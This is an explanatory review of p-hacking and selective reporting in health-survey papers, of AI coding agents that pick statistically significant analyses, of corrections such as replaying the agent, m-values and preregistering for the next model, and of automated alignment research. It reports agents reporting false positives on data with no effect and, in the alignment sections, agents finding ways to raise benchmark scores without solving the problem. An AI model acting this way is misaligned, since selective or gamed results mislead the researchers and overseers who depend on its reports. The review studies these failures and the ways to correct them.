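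Suchak and colleagues looked closely at 14 papers on one blood measure of inflammation and found signs of selective data use. Ten of the papers used only some of the available years. Two papers tested the measure's link with diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had data on both the measure and diabetes from 1999 to 2020. A team could produce this pattern by trying several periods and reporting the best one, or by dropping years when the survey had not yet measured something else the team needed. Suchak and colleagues say they cannot tell which papers involved HARKing, but they fault authors for not explaining their choices.

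They also examined 28 papers that each reported a significant predictor of depression. When they treated the 28 results as one set and corrected for multiple comparisons, only 13 remained significant. The other 15 may still be true, because the correction is strict. But it accounts only for published tests, and nobody knows how many unpublished ones there were.

Thirteen of the 28 p-values (46%) lie between 0.02 and 0.05, whereas tests with 80% power would produce only about 15% of their significant results in that range. P-hacking could explain the excess, but so could publishing only the significant results from honest tests of weak or nonexistent effects.

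Many of the newer papers also repeat one another. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) reports 411 NHANES papers that tested the same predictor and outcome as at least one other. There were 12 such papers in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers doubled. Doubling the total would by itself roughly quadruple chance matches, which leaves most of the increase unexplained. Three questions had six papers each, all using the same survey, so their agreement adds little evidence.

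The surge extends beyond NHANES. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) used publication counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast how many later papers would use each of 36 health datasets. For nine datasets, the count exceeded the forecast by more than the margin of error. Those nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, about 11,600 more than forecast. Titles had also become more formulaic. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US public health database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69% in three years.

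### How much of the surge is due to AI

Neither Suchak's team nor Spick's determined which papers involved AI use, so the case for AI as the cause rests mostly on timing. The timing only partly fits, because the 33 NHANES papers in 2022 were already about eight times the earlier yearly average, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year. Something else must have started the rise, possibly free software packages that download and prepare NHANES data, or paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications.

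The geography of the papers also suggests that more than AI was involved. Of the papers that Suchak and colleagues found, 2 of the 25 from 2014 to 2020 had a main author based in China, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021 to 2024. Language models spread much more widely than that. In the larger study, output also rose sharply at different times for different datasets: in 2023 for NHANES, in 2024 for a database of adverse drug reactions, and most sharply in 2025 for CDC WONDER. This looks like people copying a successful method from one dataset to the next. AI probably makes the method faster to follow, and most of the growth came after ChatGPT. But Spick and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish paper mills from individuals working with language models, and that some of the growth may be legitimate, since UK Biobank, for example, has released new data.

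A common reply to worries about AI is that researchers have always had reasons to publish positive results, and the history supports this. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, published 17 years before ChatGPT's release, Ioannidis (2005) blamed flexible analysis, prejudice, financial interests and the pursuit of statistical significance.

Research on stock returns provides a more direct test of whether explanations were better when people wrote them. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) matched 200 published predictors with ones found by mechanically searching 29,000 accounting ratios. After the original study periods ended, the mined predictors kept 51% of their average returns, and the published ones did only slightly better. Published predictors with risk-based explanations did no better than the mined ones,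 which suggests that theories written and refereed by people had added very little. Novy-Marx and Velikov say that referees and editors often insist on an "economic story" even when other researchers could explain the result better.

The reply is largely right about motives but less reassuring about the number of papers. Incentives determine what researchers would like to publish, but the time each paper takes limits how many they can write. If a program can write four theories for a result in minutes, output can rise sharply even if motives stay the same. The finance demonstration shows that papers now take less time to produce, and the NHANES counts are consistent with the expected rise in output, but neither shows how many of the extra papers exist because of AI. It is also unclear how much of the decline in statements of null results since ChatGPT's release is due to AI.

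Novy-Marx and Velikov point out that the tools that make it easy to test thousands of predictors also make it easier to replicate a finding and test it further. But researchers still need a reason to do this work, and journals have long rewarded new findings more than replications.

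## Ways to prevent or correct selective support

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four AI agents simulated data from a trial of an employment programme that had no effect. The data covered 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme, and nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, measured six and twelve months later. The researchers told the agents that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. They encouraged the agents to explore the data, but also asked them to explain their choice of finding and discuss how exploratory it was.

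Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result on 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88% and GPT-6-Luna on 98%. A single test fixed in advance would have found one on about 5%. The individual analyses were sound, however. Luna's finished programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time when the researchers ran them on fresh data with no effects. The false findings came from the choice of analysis, so a referee checking the code line by line would have found no mistake.

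The agents were partly doing as the user asked, but many researchers could write a prompt like this one without thinking of it as a request for p-hacking. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment in which agents received opposing views on immigration. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents' findings again followed their assigned views. With Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent reported a significant result in its assigned direction. (They also measured the original gap in Z statistics from a figure in the earlier paper and got 4.2, not the 5.7 in its text.) Newer models may be harder to sway with an opinion, but Luna still searched for significant results when asked for something compelling.

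### Why the agents' own corrections fail

The usual remedy for running many tests is to make each one stricter. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, and the Holm correction is slightly more lenient. The Sol, Sonnet and Opus agents corrected nearly all their significant findings, typically for more than 300 tests, and Luna corrected 58% of its own. But the agents never returned the corrected p-value as the headline finding, and only 7% to 25% of the reports with significant findings gave it in the opening.

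Reporting the corrected p-value first would not be enough, because a valid correction needs a list of tests fixed before anyone sees the data, including those the agent would have run if the data had looked different. The agents counted only the tests they ran. For example, Sol counted 26 specifications when it analysed data from a well-known study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs, and its Holm correction raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and at least a quarter of the runs ended with an analysis that was not among the original 26. Together, the runs produced 129 distinct analyses. Multiplying 0.027 by even 38 gives more than 1, so correcting for a list long enough to be valid would raise the p-value to its maximum of 1, leaving no support for the finding.

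Such a correction is also too strict for an agent that would have reported the same analysis whatever the data showed. Sol reported the same analysis for all 49 simulated datasets with a real effect that the researchers examined. It corrected for 18 tests on 40 of them and made no correction on the other nine. With these corrections, 30 of the 49 true findings remained significant, compared with 39 under a correction for how strongly the results had influenced Sol's choice of analysis.

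### The selection multiplier

That second correction follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and the test is sound. The probability of a p-value of *u* or less is then simply *u*. But readers see this p-value only because the agent chose this analysis, so they need the probability of so small a p-value *given that choice*:

P(p ≤ u | chosen) = P(p ≤ u) × P(chosen | p ≤ u) ÷ P(chosen) = u × λ(u).

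The selection multiplier, λ(u) = P(chosen | p ≤ u) ÷ P(chosen), is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is at most *u*, divided by the overall probability that it chooses the analysis. The corrected p-value is the reported p-value, *p*, multiplied by λ(p).

If the results have no influence on the choice of analysis, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value does not change. With a multiplier of 2.42, a p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.073, which is no longer significant. An agent that chose an analysis only when it was significant at the 5% level would have a multiplier of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, which would raise the same p-value to 0.60. In the trial with no effects, the median estimate for Luna was 19, so Luna was behaving almost exactly like such an agent.

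The figure of 2.42 comes from a less extreme case. Gunsilius and colleagues wrote to Luna as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to lead a policy brief with the most compelling finding. Luna estimated the relationship between immigration and six welfare attitudes, and all six estimates were negative. It chose the attitude to government support for the unemployed because that had "the clearest negative estimate", although it had described the extra regressions in its log as a check on breadth, not a search for results. The think tank was unlikely to welcome this finding, so Luna was selecting for significance rather than for the user's politics. The finding's p-value rose from 0.0123 to 0.030 after correction. It was still significant, which is a reminder that a selected finding is not necessarily false.

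### Replaying the agent

Nobody can calculate the multiplier by reading a model's code, but an agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of the first attempt. The researchers estimate the multiplier as follows:

1. Save the program that produced the agent's final result.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data. For immigration, each contained everyone from 16 of the 46 countries.
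3. Run the saved program on every subsample, and separate those with a p-value at least as small as the reported one from the rest.
4. Give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt and no hint that this is a repeat.
5. Ask each copy to state the model and null hypothesis it settled on. Then show it the original agent's description and ask whether the two match.
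6. Compare how often the copies chose the original analysis in the two groups.

If a₁ is the share of matches among the favourable subsamples and a₀ the share among the rest, the overall chance of choosing the analysis under the null is u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀. The corrected p-value is therefore

u × a₁ ÷ [u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀].

In the immigration example, the copies chose the original analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and on 32 of 500 other subsamples (6.4%). With u = 0.0123, the formula gives 0.030.

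The replay test cut Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1% on the simulated trial with no effects, and from 97% to 5.9% on data from three published studies with a shuffled or invented treatment. However, it missed more real effects than a test fixed in advance. When the researchers added an effect that a fixed test would detect 79% of the time, the replay test detected it 49.5% of the time. For a larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%.

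Replaying an analysis takes hundreds of agent runs for one result. The 5.1% figure required 640 replays per dataset, and the minimum-wage example used 3,000. If each replay cost $1.68, as runs did in the study by Miao and colleagues, 640 would cost about $1,100. That is small compared with the cost of a clinical trial, but a lot for someone who wants a quick analysis of a public dataset.

Several assumptions must also hold. The people, firms or countries in the data must be independent of one another, which rules out most time series and spatial data. The p-value must be one that would have been valid if the researcher had fixed the analysis beforehand. The agent must describe its own analysis correctly and recognise a match, an assumption the researchers call "trust your agent". Its choices on small samples must also resemble its choices on the full data. If they do not, extra replays cannot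 correct the estimate.

The method depends on the agent returning to the same analysis reasonably often, which is the assumption most likely to fail. For 19 of Luna's 99 analyses of the trial with no effects, none of the replays produced the original analysis again, and the researchers treated those results as not significant. Vaguer prompts would make this more common, so the method works least well for open-ended requests, where it is probably most needed.

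Replaying also cannot correct for selection by the user. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the data. If someone reads the first answer, rewords the request and runs it again, the replays don't repeat that choice. They also don't repeat the choice of a user who runs an agent twenty times and keeps the one answer they like, because the replays begin from that run. The correction also accounts only for chance results. If countries with many immigrants differ from the others in some way that the regression leaves out, a corrected p-value is just as misleading as the original.

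A journal apparently can't skip these steps by approving certain models, because the amount of selection depends on the task as well as the model. On the minimum-wage data, Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1 and declined to lead with the smallest p-value from "about 30 looks". But the same model reported significant effects in 74% of the datasets that contained no real effect. Someone therefore has to measure selection for each study.

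### Comparing a result with other analyses

Miao and colleagues developed the m-value from their experiment with opposing personas, and it answers a different question. A p-value describes how unusual a result would be if the analysis stayed the same and the data varied. The m-value describes how unusual it is if the data stay the same and the analysis varies. If T is the result of a randomly drawn reasonable analysis and t is the reported result, then

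m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t).

Suppose 1% of reasonable analyses give an estimate as low as the reported one or lower. The m-value is then 0.02.

The researchers estimate it with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes short descriptions of researchers with opposing views and one with no stated view. Agents work from each description as in the persona experiment, but the program keeps every specification they fit, not only the one they would report. An AI reviewer then removes specifications with major errors. For immigration and welfare, 4,392 of more than 6,000 specifications remained, and the process cost about $100. Anyone can then compare a published result on the same question with this pool.

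Of 897 analyses by human teams who had worked on the same data, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the pool of agents' analyses. If the teams' results had been typical of the pool, only 5% would have. The excess was larger among statistically significant results, where 40% of the human analyses were that extreme, compared with 16.7% of the agents'.

The researchers see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. That is plausible, but human analysts also use methods that agents don't. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent in the pool used, and such an analysis can land in the tail just because its method is different. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents a set of questions about stock-market quality that human teams had already studied. Every agent fitted a trend regression, and none used the relative-change method that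 58% of the human teams had chosen, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this.

The m-value makes it harder to search a thousand analyses and publish the strangest, but someone can still pick a convenient result from the middle of the pool without getting a low m-value. Luna's finding for the think tank had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23 when Gunsilius and colleagues compared it with 811 analyses by agents with different instructions, even though the replays showed clear selection. A low m-value does not prove error either, since the unusual analysis may deal with a problem that all the others ignored.

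The m-value can depend heavily on which agents are in the pool. In an example from Gunsilius and colleagues, adding a group of fiercely anti-immigration agents could make an extreme negative estimate look ordinary, even though the data and the reported analysis stayed the same. Changing the model made little difference in practice. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the pool with GPT-5.4, the original and rebuilt pools agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. Two pools that each put a random 13.5% of analyses below 0.05 would agree on about 77%. Miao and colleagues have not shown that the m-value would be equally stable with other personas.

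### Who decides which analyses are reasonable

Any comparison of this kind needs a rule for which analyses to include. Including many bad analyses can make a solid result look fragile, and a fragile result can look solid if the pool contains only close variants of the published analysis. A researcher who writes the rule after seeing the estimates can make the result look either way. In the immigration study, the AI reviewer that agreed poorly with human experts decided which analyses to include.

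Gao and Xiao divide the work so that no agent judges its own proposals. One agent reads a published paper's data and code and lists every analytic choice the authors could have made differently. A second agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, according to whether it is justified by theory, statistically sound and different enough from the others. It also decides how to test for significance. Both agents finish before anyone estimates an alternative, so the second agent can't reject an option because of its result. A third agent then runs the approved combinations, and a fourth checks the code.

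They applied this to ten papers from a leading management journal, at a median cost of $56 each. The second agent rated 952 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. All ten papers' original estimates were reproducible, but some conclusions held up much better than others under different analysis choices. The effect usually kept its direction but often lost its statistical significance. For two papers, no approved specification gave a significant result in the published direction.

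In three papers, the second agent rated the authors' headline choice as invalid. Either the authors or the agent may have made a mistake, and outsiders cannot tell which because Gao and Xiao kept the papers anonymous to protect the authors. The method also misses any option that the first agent fails to list, and it counts near-identical specifications as separate votes. Gao and Xiao do not want people to treat the results as automatic verdicts, which seems right.

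Letting agents argue until they agree would probably not settle what is reasonable. In the stock-market experiment, written reviews by other agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. Agents converged much more after reading the five top-rated reports, but largely by copying. Of the agents that had used dollars to measure trading volume, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. A better safeguard is to publish the full list of included and excluded options with reasons, and have people who know the field check some of the decisions before they see any estimates.

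### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration avoids most of these difficulties. If the plan contains one hypothesis and one complete specification, there is no selection to correct for, so the chance of detecting the smaller effect in the simulated trial stays at 79% instead of falling to 49.5%.

If nobody knows enough to write a plan, the researcher can split the data at random, let the agent explore one half, and test its chosen analysis once on the other half. The smaller sample reduces the test's power. A test with 79% power on the full trial would have about 50% on half of it, and somewhat less if the agent sometimes chose an outcome the programme had not affected. The replay test achieved similar power but needed 240 agent runs instead of one. Splitting the data also protects against a user who rewrites the prompt, as long as neither the user nor the agent has seen the second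 half.

Both methods depend on the planner not having seen the data. A registration date proves little when the data were already public, as with the NHANES health survey, because a researcher can have an agent search them first, then register the best specification and "test" it. A vague plan also lets a researcher choose the analysis after seeing the results, since "adjust for relevant confounders" could describe dozens of specifications. Someone can also register several plans privately and mention only the one that worked. AsPredicted, a registration site, flags and blocks near-duplicates, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after a delay, but neither can show what a person looked at before registering.

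### When a language model labels the data

A fixed statistical test offers less protection if a language model supplies the data. Social scientists now often use a language model to label thousands of texts, for instance by whether a speech treats an issue in economic terms, and then test whether the labels differ between parties. They must choose a model, a prompt and several settings, and different choices would have produced different labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) use the term "LLM hacking" for false conclusions that result from these choices, intentionally or not.

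Researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The larger models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. But by choosing among these models and prompts, someone who wanted an effect could get a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 68.3% of those with a true effect.

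These error rates look somewhat worse than they are. "True" means the conclusion from human labels, and a hypothesis counts as having no effect if those labels give a p-value above 0.05. A study with p = 0.06 from human labels and p = 0.04 from a model's labels would count as a false discovery, though the two results are practically the same. This must explain part of why errors approached 70% for results near the threshold. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

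Careful prompt-writing made little difference on average, accounting for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. Deliberate hacking was still easy, because a person who tries many prompts needs only one to work. Human labels helped more. Using only 100 human labels and no model labels gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for mixing the two without a correction. However, a sample that small will miss many real effects. Statistical corrections that combine both kinds of label brought false positives down to the expected rate, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

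A researcher can get around ordinary preregistration by privately testing prompts on an existing model, finding one that gives the desired labels and then registering that prompt. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests registering the study for a model that nobody can use yet. The researcher develops the method on current models and registers the prompt, settings, test and a precise rule for which future models qualify, then runs the study on the first qualifying model to come out. In the paper's sample of releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the median wait would have been about ten days.

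They tried this on two questions with known answers. The first was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The second was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which should be about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or put calories lower on the second day at least 53% of the time. The next model blocked 17 of 23 hacks on the first question (74%) and 32 of 44 on the second (73%). They had also registered their own experiment, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, blocked six of the seven hacks that had worked on the model before it.

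The thresholds were loose. Only two of the 44 calorie hacks reached 59%, the level needed for significance in a one-sided test on 100 pairs, so most were small fluctuations that no journal would have accepted as a finding. Of the 184 valid combinations on the calorie question, 44 (24%) passed the threshold. Among those that had passed on one model, 27% passed on the next, so having worked once gave a prompt hardly any advantage, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. On peer reviews, the advantage was larger (26% against about 12%), so some hacks do carry over.

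Waiting for a new model removes much of the benefit of searching for a prompt that gives the desired result. It doesn't correct a bias that successive models share. If they all mistake formal prose for AI writing, the next one will repeat the error. The researcher could also register many prompts in private and report only a favorable one. Finally, the protocol covers only the labels, so the statistical test must be fixed in advance too.

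### Trying to prove the claim wrong

A team can follow all of these rules and still run only tests that its hypothesis was bound to pass. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that researchers should use agents mainly to find out how a claim could fail, and that a result is incomplete without the best available attempt to refute it. Serious checks used to take weeks, which gave authors an excuse for leaving them out. If an agent can produce a supporting analysis with almost no effort from the researchers, it can produce a critical one just as easily.

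Researchers illustrated selective support with NHANES data on vitamin D and depression. They told one AI agent to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms, and another to find no relationship. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first reported that an extra 10 units of vitamin D was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006), and the second reported no evidence of a link (p = 0.855).

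The two results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval ran from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to detect a link that small, so it did not show that the link was absent. An agent used as a critic can "refute" almost any finding this way, by choosing a noisy enough method. It has as many analytic choices as an agent told to support the claim, so somebody has to decide beforehand which result would count as a failure.

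In one existing system, POPPER, an agent works out what should be true if a hypothesis holds, tests those predictions one by one and converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null is true. The program can multiply the e-values as it goes, and under the null the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many tests it runs. This limits the false support that it could get by testing until something works. According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER performed about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates and took much less time, but so far it has only analysed existing databases.

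More analysis of the same data often can't show whether a correlation is causal. People with depression may have less vitamin D because they go out less and get less sun, and a hundred more regressions on NHANES wouldn't rule that out. A trial that gave vitamin D to a random half of volunteers would test whether low vitamin D contributes to depression, since only that explanation predicts fewer symptoms in the treated group. Fa and Culjak want agents to design experiments like this one, and they think the output of an AI analysis should count as a hypothesis until someone has run them. That seems too strict for questions where no experiment is possible.

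### A checklist for readers

For a study in which AI chose the analysis or produced the data, these questions are worth asking:

- Did the researchers fix the question and the full specification before they or the agent could see the data? If the data were already public, a registration date does not answer this.
- What did they ask the agent for, word for word, and how many prompts, models and reruns did they try?
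- Have they released the log of every analysis, including the discarded ones?
- If the agent picked the analysis, did they replay it or test the result on data that neither they nor the agent had seen?
- Is there a corrected p-value further down that is much larger than the one in the summary?
- Who ruled out the alternative analyses, and had they already seen the estimates?
- If a language model labelled the data, does the conclusion agree with a sample that people labelled?
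- Which result would have counted against the claim, and did anyone run a test that could have produced it?

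## AI-generated alignment proposals and automated alignment experiments

AI companies may soon hand much of their alignment research to AI agents, because human researchers alone might not keep pace with AI progress. Some of this work has a clear score, such as how often a model complies with requests designed to get round its safety training, but some doesn't, such as forecasting the risks of systems that nobody has built yet. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at Arcadia Impact tested AI on both kinds of work. The agents were very good at raising scores, but most models did little better than chance at picking the research proposals that experts preferred.

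### Ten researchers and 135 safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good safety proposals from weak ones. The study began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have prompted these proposals, then wrote 80 new proposals for each of 45 questions. Automated filters, with some human feedback, cut each set of 80 to three, partly by favouring proposals that resembled the human ones. This left 135 proposals of about 250 words each.

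Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, a 3 the level of a research trainee, and a 5 the level of an experienced full-time researcher. About half the scores were 1 or 2, and only 2% were 5. The instructions made it fairly clear that Claude had written the proposals, which may have lowered the scores.

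Four researchers independently scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question and compared it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Random preferences would agree 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
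|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The reported increase in agreement, from 53% to 68%, reflects both discussion and a filter that keeps only strongly confident judgements. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, and the 68% covers only 65 of 353 comparisons. For most pairs of proposals, one experienced researcher's preference barely predicted another's. Discussion does seem to have helped the confident raters, because averaging their original scores with their partners' gave only 57% agreement.

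The discussions show why the researchers disagreed so often. A model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23% of them, the researchers had different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave. In 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

For the final benchmark, the team kept pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Including pairs from different questions, this gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. A model gets a pair right if it picks the proposal that the confident researcher preferred. Researchers in the other discussion pair gave that proposal the higher score 77% of the time, which the team uses as its estimate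 of expert accuracy.

The 77% agreement figure is uncertain. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, and the figure could have ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the team dropped to meet the limit. The team also chose its filters partly because they raised agreement in the same data, so a new group of raters might agree less. On the other hand, the estimate often combines scores from two people who use the scale differently, which may lower agreement. Among pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs.

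### Models at close to chance

The 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested scored between 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 60% (Claude Fable 5), with an average of 52%. Guessing would produce about the same spread. If 19 people each flipped a coin for all 92 pairs, the best of them would also be expected to score about 60%.

However, Fable 5 probably does have some ability. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. These results are less likely to be due to luck. But the ranking of the other models is mostly noise, and strength at other tasks did not predict accuracy. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%.

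The newest model in the test came out in July 2026, and later ones may do better, as GPT-6 Astra's results in *InsightPro* suggest.

The comparison with experts is also somewhat unfair to the models. In the online comments on *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. The reply conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Before discussion, strongly confident researchers with a two-point preference between proposals for different questions agreed with the other raters only 59% of the time. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the models could not search the web, so neither group had much chance to form a considered opinion.

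In 18 of the 92 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Most models did worse than chance on these pairs, and Fable 5's accuracy was 31%. Raters were told to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, because all the proposals answered it adequately. The models saw the same instructions, but 42% of their written justifications for same-question pairs relied mainly on this criterion, compared with 5% for other pairs. When the team hid the question, the average accuracy of five leading models rose by 17 percentage points, to about 47%.

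Removing this bias only brought the models back to chance, and the sample was only 18 pairs. But the same-question case matters most in practice, because someone looking for a project will usually ask one question and choose among the answers. A model that favours the most direct answer may also pass over a proposal that shows the question is the wrong one to ask.

The models also weighed importance and novelty differently than the researchers did. When Baig and colleagues asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more important, the answers closely matched the models' own overall preferences (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83) but hardly matched the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). The models' answers about novelty matched the researchers' preferences fairly well (0.36 to 0.51) but correlated only weakly with the models' own. The models could apparently recognise the novelty that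 researchers valued, but didn't use it when choosing between proposals.

A blind trial gives some idea of how AI proposals compare with human ones, though it tested only two AI proposals and so proves little. In December 2025, the team entered the two in the first selection round for the fellowship. People had judged them the best of 40 that an earlier AI system had written. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. None of the selectors noticed that an AI had written them.

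### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Agents have done much better on alignment problems with a numerical score. One is weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for people who have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and researchers use these labels to train a stronger model that they hope will outperform its teacher. They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

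PGR = (S − W) ÷ (C − W).

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training with the teacher's help, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training with correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it is as accurate as it would be with correct labels. If W is 60% and C is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means S is about 65%, and a PGR of 0.97 means S is about 79%.

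In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five days and 800 combined hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* puts the cost of the agents' work at about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

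The comparison favours the agents because they had far more working hours and could invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the test score each time, so the 0.97 is the best of many results on the same test. Choosing the best score is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but it makes results on other data more informative than the 0.97.

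Those results were mixed. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to new datasets, adjusting only the settings. The best one also worked for checking mathematics answers and computer code. The other worked for mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse on code. The team also tried one method, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they could have drawn better initial judgements out of the model, and they may be right, but so far there is no evidence of a benefit at that scale.

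The agents did best when each started from a different broad research direction. Without assigned directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. This resembles the repetition that Si and colleagues saw when they asked one model for thousands of ideas. Detailed ideas written in advance worked much worse than broad directions, partly because many that sounded principled failed.

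The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. None of the researchers had predicted these, and when they tried to block them, agents found new ones. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets, and they expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from having ideas to designing good tests.

### Ten alignment failures

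Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used several tests at once, which makes it harder to raise a score by exploiting one of them. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents had to find a way to reduce the failure in a small open model by training it for about 30 minutes on one chip.

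The agents' score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much a method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean of these results, which lowers the score when results are uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If any benchmark result fails to improve, the score is zero.

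The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success). They closed 82% for deception, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* gives an average of 85% over several runs, so that result was not a fluke.

The researchers also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better in nearly all of the behavioural audits, in which another AI invents scenarios and talks to the model to provoke the failure. The hidden benchmarks and audits are much better evidence than the weak-to-strong score, because the agents never received their results.

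However, one of the study's experiments shows that a method can do well on a hidden benchmark without working in general. A team of agents worked on prompt injection, where a model follows instructions planted in the text it is reading, with only one benchmark as its target. The best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the hidden one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2% and −12%, so it made the model worse on one of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should work on as many benchmarks as possible.

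Higher leaderboard scores also did not always mean better behaviour. The deception audits used a scale from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. The original model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they leave open whether progress really levels off.

The claim that the methods preserved general capability needs qualification, because the training probably made the models worse at following instructions. The check rejected a method only if a capability score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten out of ten would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. Some runs used the same original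 model, so the true odds are less extreme.

Claude Sonnet 5 also trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, its best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Here, the agent was trying to raise the audit score itself, so this result is weaker evidence than the results on the hidden benchmarks. It also covers only the ten failures in the study.

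### Human ideas and the agents' own

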